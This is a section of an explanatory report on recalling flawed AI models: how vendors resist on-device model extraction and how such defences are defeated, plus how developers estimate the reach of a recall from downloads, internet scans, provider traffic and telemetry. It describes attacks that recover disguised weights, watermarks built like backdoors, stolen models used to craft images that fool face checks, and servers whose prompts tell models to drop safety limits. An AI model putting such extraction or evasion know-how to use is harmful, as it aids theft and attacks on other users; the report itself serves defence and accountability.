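Vendors can make extraction harder in several ways, and the table gives an example of each. The drawbacks listed for encryption and for running the whole model in secure hardware come from Wang and colleagues' tests, and the others come from the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues.

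| Defence | Example | Reported cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file | An 8-gigabyte language model | 0.9 seconds to decrypt | Copying the weights from memory |
| Disguising the model's structure | DynaMO | 28.1% more memory | Recovering 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76% |
| Making the model work only in its own app | MMGuard | 449 milliseconds at startup, on average | Altering or studying the app that makes the check |
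| Running the whole model in secure hardware | TZ-LLM | 5.2% to 28.3% longer before the answer starts | Physical attacks on the memory |
| Running part of the model in secure hardware | ArrowCloak | 46% overhead compared with the same split without a disguise | Building a close substitute |
| Watermarking | THEMIS | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy | Copying and running the model |

Secure hardware is the strongest of these protections. Many phones have a protected area of memory that the rest of the phone, including the main operating system, can't read. If the model runs entirely inside that area, even an owner who has taken control of the operating system can't simply copy the weights.

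These protected areas were designed for programs much smaller than a language model. Llama 3 8B takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and ordinary phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory in total. A phone could set aside 8 gigabytes permanently, but then other apps would run short. If it cleared the space only when someone asked a question, the user would have to wait.

Wang and colleagues measured how long a model running in a device's protected area takes to start answering, using a small development board. The simplest arrangement took 11.6 seconds to set up the software, clear the memory, and load and decrypt the weights. It then took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the protected area couldn't use the board's AI processor. With that processor, this step is 12.5 times faster and would take about 13 seconds.

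The researchers' own system, TZ-LLM, starts calculating with the first weights while it loads the rest, and lets the protected area temporarily use the AI processor. Compared with a similar system without the protection, answers started 5.2% to 28.3% later on average, depending on the model and the test. At those rates, a two-second wait would become about 2.1 to 2.6 seconds. The rest of the answer came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Most users would probably accept these delays, but TZ-LLM is a prototype, and a phone maker would still have to build something similar into its products.

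A less demanding approach does only a small part of the work inside the protected area. The phone disguises the weights, does the heavy calculations with them on its ordinary processor, and then corrects the results inside the protected area. Suppose a weight is 0.6 and the disguise adds 0.25, so the ordinary processor receives 0.85. If the input is 2, the processor returns 1.7. The protected area subtracts 2 × 0.25 and gets 1.2, the correct result of 2 × 0.6.

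The protected area must be able to undo the disguise with far less work than the original calculation, or handing the work over would be pointless. This limits how complicated the disguise can be. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published schemes, including ArrowCloak, leave similar patterns in the disguised weights. They used those patterns and the public model the vendor had built on to make substitutes that performed about as well as the protected models. They tested models with up to 1.5 billion weights. A vendor that trained its model from scratch would probably be less exposed, because an attacker would have no public version to start from.

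Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which defeated their attack on average. They tested it only against that attack and do not claim that it is secure against others.

Such substitutes would complicate a recall, because a search for the original file's hash would miss them and they may not have the fault that led to the recall.

### Proving where a copy came from

A watermark can help a model's owner recognise a copy, though it doesn't prevent copying. THEMIS changes some of the weights so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a secret mark, such as a small square in one corner. The owner can then test a suspicious app by sending it marked pictures, without seeing the model inside it.

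Suppose the model sorts pictures into ten categories, and an unrelated model would put a marked picture in the chosen category a tenth of the time. The unrelated model would have about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of doing so for at least eight out of ten marked pictures, so eight matches would be strong evidence of copying.

THEMIS marked the models in 327 of the 403 Google Play apps it was tested on (81.14%). It has to extract a model from its app before marking it, so it must have extracted usable models from at least those 327 apps.

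THEMIS is meant for app stores, which could mark models before publishing the apps and later check other apps for the marks. A store that found a stolen copy could stop offering the app that contained it. If each version of a model had its own mark, the store could also tell whether an app was using a withdrawn version, even if the app's maker had encrypted the model file. But the maker would still have to replace the withdrawn version, and a person running the model at home would never submit it to a store for checking.

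According to the 2026 survey, a thief can also interfere with the test by converting the stolen model to another format or having the app alter the model's inputs and outputs. Either change can keep the model from giving the expected responses without disrupting normal use. Huang and colleagues tested THEMIS on image models, so their results provide little evidence of how well a watermark would work in Gemini Nano.

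THEMIS watermarks models using the same methods as someone planting a backdoor. The owner's purpose is harmless, but an outside researcher who found the secret mark might reasonably report it as a flaw.

### How extraction changes the result of an update

A few thousand extracted copies barely change the share of copies that an update corrects. Suppose 100 million devices have a faulty model, the update reaches 90 million of them, and people hold another 5,000 extracted copies. Counting those copies lowers the reach from 90% to 89.9955%. The vendor would help far more people by updating the 10 million devices that the update missed.

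A popular upload could have a larger effect. NousResearch's ungated copy of Llama 3 8B was downloaded about 250,000 times in a month. If an extracted model were downloaded that often every month for a year, and each download became a separate copy that someone kept, about 3 million copies would be outside the update channel and the reach would fall to about 87%. The Gemini Nano uploads drew so few likes that they probably had far fewer downloads, though likes are a poor guide to downloads.

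Extracted copies also make up a growing share of the faulty copies that remain, because a phone that missed the update may still install it later, while an extracted copy cannot receive it. If the number of uncorrected devices halved every three months, the 10 million would fall below 5,000 in two years and nine months, and most of the remaining faulty copies would then be extracted ones. In practice this would probably take longer, because the last devices tend to update slowly, as Tesla found with the last cars in its Autopilot recall.

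Someone who extracts a model can also use it to attack other users. An attacker with a copy of a model that checks for a live face can test thousands of fake images on it, then use one that fools it on a banking app. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that used models on the phone, so such attacks could be profitable. Replacing the model on customers' phones may stop an attack designed for the old version, but phones that haven't updated remain exposed.

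A fast update is more valuable once someone has published a vendor's model. The vendor also has a reason to tell users that an old version is circulating, since attackers can already study it. A vendor that can't afford secure hardware could still limit the damage by keeping important decisions off the phone. For example, a bank could repeat the face check on its own server before approving a loan, using a model that its customers never receive.

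## Measuring how much of the installed base was reached

Unlike a carmaker issuing a recall, the developer of an open-weight model has no fixed list of copies, so it has to estimate the installed base from downloads, published derivatives, internet scans and providers' traffic.

### What a download count includes

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files in a repository as a download. By default, the counted file is config.json, a short settings file. Requests for only the file's details also count, so a program that checks at startup whether its stored copy is current can add to the total without downloading anything. If fifty machines restart every night and each makes one such request, they add 1,500 "downloads" in a thirty-day month, though none has received new weights.

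The count may also miss people who fetch only the weights, without requesting one of the watched files, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. For compressed models in the GGUF format, every file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository containing one model at ten levels of compression adds ten downloads. For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that all the files a user fetches from one IP address within five minutes count as a single download.

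Download totals can also change later. Users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, discuss all-time totals that fell from one day to the next, and one reply suggests treating the falls as revisions. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for researchers by yjernite lists the removal of spam downloads, VPNs and cloud machines with changing addresses among the reasons the counts are unreliable.

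These problems matter less when only comparing models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, repeated its analysis without the most downloaded models and got nearly the same results. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models in *The ATOM Report* and also think the broad trends hold. But measuring a recall's reach requires a count of the copies. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that local copying lowers the totals while automated tests inflate them, particularly for small models, so a developer can't correct the totals by multiplying by a fixed factor.

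*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download history, with duplicates removed, and describes the public download counts as less precise. Hugging Face's standard tool for paying publishers shows total downloads for each repository, according to its *Publisher Analytics* page. A developer planning a recall could ask Hugging Face for the internal history of its own repository, with duplicates removed.

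Companies that download models have a similar gap in their records. Hugging Face can show a paying organisation how much data each member has downloaded and when they last downloaded any, but not which repositories the data came from. If three engineers each downloaded 16 gigabytes in the week before a recall, their employer would have to ask them which files they had downloaded.

Even a perfect download count would measure the copies supplied, because nothing happens to the count when somebody deletes the file.

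### Derivatives that publishers declare

Lambert and Brand count a model's modified versions using the field where publishers name the model they started from. They leave out versions with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone has only repackaged for personal machines, in formats such as GGUF. These exclusions suit a study of which models people build on, but a recall has to include the repackaged copies because many people run them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of model servers exposed to the internet, found that 4-bit versions made up 72% of the formats it recorded.

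This count misses unlabelled repositories like those 10a Labs found. It also misses commercial products, since a company that sells a model as its own has no public repository in which to name the base. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, based its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor, Anysphere's model might have it too, but a search of Hugging Face for declared derivatives would not find that model.

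### Scanning the internet for model servers

Some copies on private machines can be detected remotely. Ollama can answer requests from other computers, and if the machine's owner leaves it open to the internet, anyone can get a list of the models it holds. Researchers can therefore try every IPv4 address and record which ones reply.

SentinelLABS, the research team of a security company, and the scanning company Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 replied on the last day. Using the yearly total as the number of servers in operation would overstate it more than ninefold. About a quarter of the addresses replied on only one day. Some of these may be the same machine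 at a new address, since cloud servers can change address when they restart.

A developer could use such scans to count the servers that list a withdrawn model before and after a recall, but the result would depend heavily on whether it counted servers or observations. In the SentinelLABS data, servers that appeared more than 100 times were 13% of all servers but produced nearly 76% of all observations, so a recall that corrected only those servers would have a reach of either 13% or nearly 76%. The higher figure is probably closer to the share of use, although a server can be online all day without anyone using it.

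Xu and colleagues also measured how often the owners of these servers installed fixes for five security flaws in Ollama itself, not in the models it runs. Only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran an upgraded one. The servers as a group became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with different versions.

Those percentages probably understate how many owners upgraded. A machine that upgraded and changed its address would look like one server leaving and another arriving, and an address that replied on only one day could not show an upgrade. But even ten times the highest rate would be only 29%. Owners update a model separately from the program, so the rate for models could differ, but the figures give little reason to expect that most private copies will receive a correction.

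Scans miss most laptops because an ordinary Ollama installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A scan can detect it only if the owner changes a setting or installs it in a way that opens it to the network. Owners whose servers do appear are probably more careless than average, and more careful owners may also update sooner. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to other programs that run models, such as vLLM.

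A scan at least produces addresses to contact. Xu and colleagues found a registered name for 43% of the addresses, and cloud and hosting companies accounted for 57% of those, or about a quarter of all the addresses. A developer could ask these companies to pass a recall notice to their customers. Someone running a server on a home connection would be harder to reach. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers it found, depending on the method.

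### Traffic at inference providers

An inference provider knows exactly how many requests it handles for each model, so its logs are the best direct record of use. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. OpenRouter's data leave out use on private machines and by customers who go directly to a cloud company. They are therefore not a representative sample for measuring a recall, although *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes them as a representative cross-section of how people use language models.

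Tokens are a better unit than spending for measuring a recall's reach, since a cheap answer can do as much harm as an expensive one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that open-weight models earn only about 15% of the money spent through OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

Counting the providers that have dropped a model is a poor substitute for counting requests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of providers listing a model doesn't show how much people use it. Suppose ten providers offer a faulty model and nine drop it, but the tenth handles 60% of the requests. The recall has then reached 90% of the providers but only 40% of the requests. The paper also found that services offering the same model differ in speed, permitted input length and error handling, so the model's name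 is weak evidence of what a provider is running.

Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. That may hold for the overall trend towards Chinese models, but the figures for Meta's Llama family vary considerably by source.

| What the researchers counted | Llama's position |
|---|---|
| Downloads tracked by Lambert and Brand, to March 2026 | 476 million, against 942 million for Qwen |
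| New declared derivatives, February 2026 | 11% |
| Tokens for the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 0%, down from 37.4% a year earlier |
| Exposed Ollama servers in the SentinelLABS scans | First among all model families |

The most likely explanation is that OpenRouter's customers moved to newer models while many people kept older Llama models on their own machines. If Meta recalled Llama and measured the result only on OpenRouter, it might find almost no one using the model there and wrongly conclude that it was no longer in use anywhere.

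### Reports from devices

Phone and browser vendors can count more directly through telemetry, the automatic reports that devices send back. The vendor's server can record which devices requested a corrected model and which finished downloading it. To learn whether a device has started using the new model, the vendor needs a further report from the device. That report only needs to include a version number, so the vendor doesn't have to collect anyone's conversations.

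Devices that are offline, or whose owners have turned reporting off, send no telemetry. If these devices are also less likely to update, a vendor that leaves them out will overstate the share of devices it reached. The vendor could estimate how many such devices there are from sales records or from reports sent before the recall, though some will no longer be in use. Telemetry also misses copies of the model that people have extracted from devices.

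### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The first finding in the full report, which is on the House Homeland Security Committee website, is that these models are already widely used but much of that use is "hard to track".

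According to Uren, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter in August. The committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" use, because companies can run the models on their own machines. The data does understate use, but nobody knows by how much. It also misses American open-weight models run this way, so a developer such as Meta would have the same problem in a recall.

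The committees compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. They argue that a model is harder to trace than equipment, since people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But a model can also be easier to replace once found, because the replacement is a file and no one has to install hardware on site. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work, which seems plausible for a company that has fine-tuned it.

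The committees learned a good deal from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which answered questions about their models in writing and in briefings. DoorDash said it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, so it could probably tell quickly whether it had a withdrawn version. The three companies were picked by the committees and are not a representative sample of American business, and smaller companies may keep worse records. Still, a developer would probably learn more about local use from a short questionnaire to a random sample of companies than from another scan of the internet.

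The Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

The proposal is meant to discourage companies from using Chinese models, which makes it a weak tool for recalls. A notice that Airbnb uses Qwen would not show which version Airbnb runs or whether it has installed a correction. The proposal would not cover American models or private users. A US government website has used an Alibaba model, and a rule for companies would presumably not cover that use either. If disclosure brings bad publicity, some companies will interpret the requirement as narrowly as they can. Once researchers announce a backdoor in a model, a public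 list of the companies that run it would help attackers.

An AI bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, would be more useful. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists this among the House report's 12 recommendations. If the bill of materials gave each model's base, exact version and file hash, and suppliers passed it to their customers privately, a company could search its own records on the day of a recall. That would also help companies that bought a product without knowing which model was inside, but it would not help trace copies on hobbyists' laptops.

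### Calculating reach

Once a developer has estimates for each group of copies, it can combine them:

Reach = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of use) × (the fraction of that use corrected or stopped)

The shares have to add up to 100% and all use the same unit, such as requests or active users. The following example uses invented figures for an open-weight model.

| Where people run the model | Share of use | Corrected or stopped | Contribution to reach |
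|---|---|---|---|
| Inference providers | 20% | 95% | 19.0% |
| Loaded fresh from the hosting platform each time | 10% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Local copies | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| All groups | 100% | | 32.5% |

The recall has almost completely succeeded with providers and the hosting platform, but it has reached less than a third of all use. If the developer left out the local copies because it couldn't count them, it would report a reach of 29 out of 30, or about 97%.

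The 5% for local copies may even be too high. If their owners upgraded at the rates seen on the exposed Ollama servers, 0.43% to 2.90%, the reach would be between 29.3% and 31.0%. The share of use on local machines affects the reach much more, and developers know least about it. With the other two groups kept in the same proportion to each other, the reach would be about 51% if local copies had half the use and about 14% if they had nine-tenths. A developer that doesn't know the local share should publish a range for the reach.

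The calculation also shows where more work would help. Persuading the last providers would add one percentage point, while raising the correction rate for local copies from 5% to 10% would add 3.5 points, though that might take far more effort.

For a model that a vendor manages on phones, the calculation has fewer parts. If the vendor can contact 90% of the phones that hold the model, and 85% of those install the correction (again, invented numbers), the correction reaches 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of the phones. The vendor can't contact 10% of the phones, and the remaining 13.5% could still update. A vendor that counted only the phones in contact with its server would report 85%.

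Both results assume that the correction works. If the new model removed the fault in 80% of the situations that used to trigger it, the recall would have prevented about 61% of the original failures (0.765 × 0.80), assuming everyone used their phones equally. Tesla's Autopilot recall shows why reach and effectiveness should be measured separately, since nearly every car received the software but its effect is still disputed.

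### People who want the flawed version

The 32.5% figure for the open-weight model describes ordinary use. Some people may want the flaw, for example because the faulty version answers dangerous requests that the corrected one refuses. They are likely to keep a copy locally, ignore the correction and look for another source if they lose access. The table adds these behaviors one at a time, using invented numbers.

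| Assumption | Reach among people who want the flaw |
|---|---|
| They use the model in the same way as everyone else | 32.5% |
| 2% of their use is on providers, 3% is loaded fresh and 95% is local | 9.65% |
| In addition, none of them corrects a local copy | 4.9% |
| In addition, four-fifths of the use that the recall stopped moves to another copy | About 1% |

A recall can reach most ordinary use and still miss most use by people who want the flaw. Suppose a larger model has 90% of its use on providers, 5% loaded fresh and 5% local, with the same correction rates as before. The recall then reaches 90.75% of use. If people who want the flaw account for one-thousandth of all use and the recall reaches only 1% of theirs, the overall figure falls to 90.66%. Both figures round to 91%, so a reader who saw only the rounded figure couldn't tell that the recall had missed almost all of this group.

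The one-thousandth figure is a guess, but SentinelLABS provides a rough comparison. It found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions. However, some people who remove safety limits don't plan to hurt anyone.

The 1% is also less plausible for a very large model such as Kimi K3, which few people have the chips to run themselves.

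The figure for ordinary use is the right measure of a recall when the flaw harms the model's own users. If the problem is a dangerous capability, the figure for people who want that capability matters far more. A developer that isn't sure whom a flaw will harm should publish both figures.

### A checklist for judging a recall

A reader can judge a developer's or vendor's claim about a recall by checking four things.

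1. Does the claim state its denominator? "95% corrected" could refer to providers, requests, phones that contacted a server or all copies in use. The number of faulty copies should appear beside the percentage, because the installed base may be growing. The exposed Ollama servers increased from 10,473 to 16,059 in a year. If the share with a faulty model had fallen from 20% to 15% over that time, the number of faulty servers would still have risen from about 2,095 to 2,409.

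2. Did anyone search for copies again? One search soon after a takedown will miss later re-uploads and servers that people set up from an old file. A developer could search after a week, a month, three months and a year, using the same terms and methods each time so that the results are comparable.

3. Did someone test the remedy on the fault itself? Testers should run the inputs that exposed the flaw, and new variations on them, through the corrected model. They should do this on providers' services and on ordinary devices as well as in the developer's laboratory, and again after later updates. It is better if some of the testers work for someone else.

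4. Does the claim describe the copies that remain? In the first example, the missing 67.5% consists of 1 point on providers' servers and 66.5 points on local machines. The developer should explain what it knows about those machines, such as whether their owners received a notice, whether they can still install the correction, and how many probably kept the old version on purpose.
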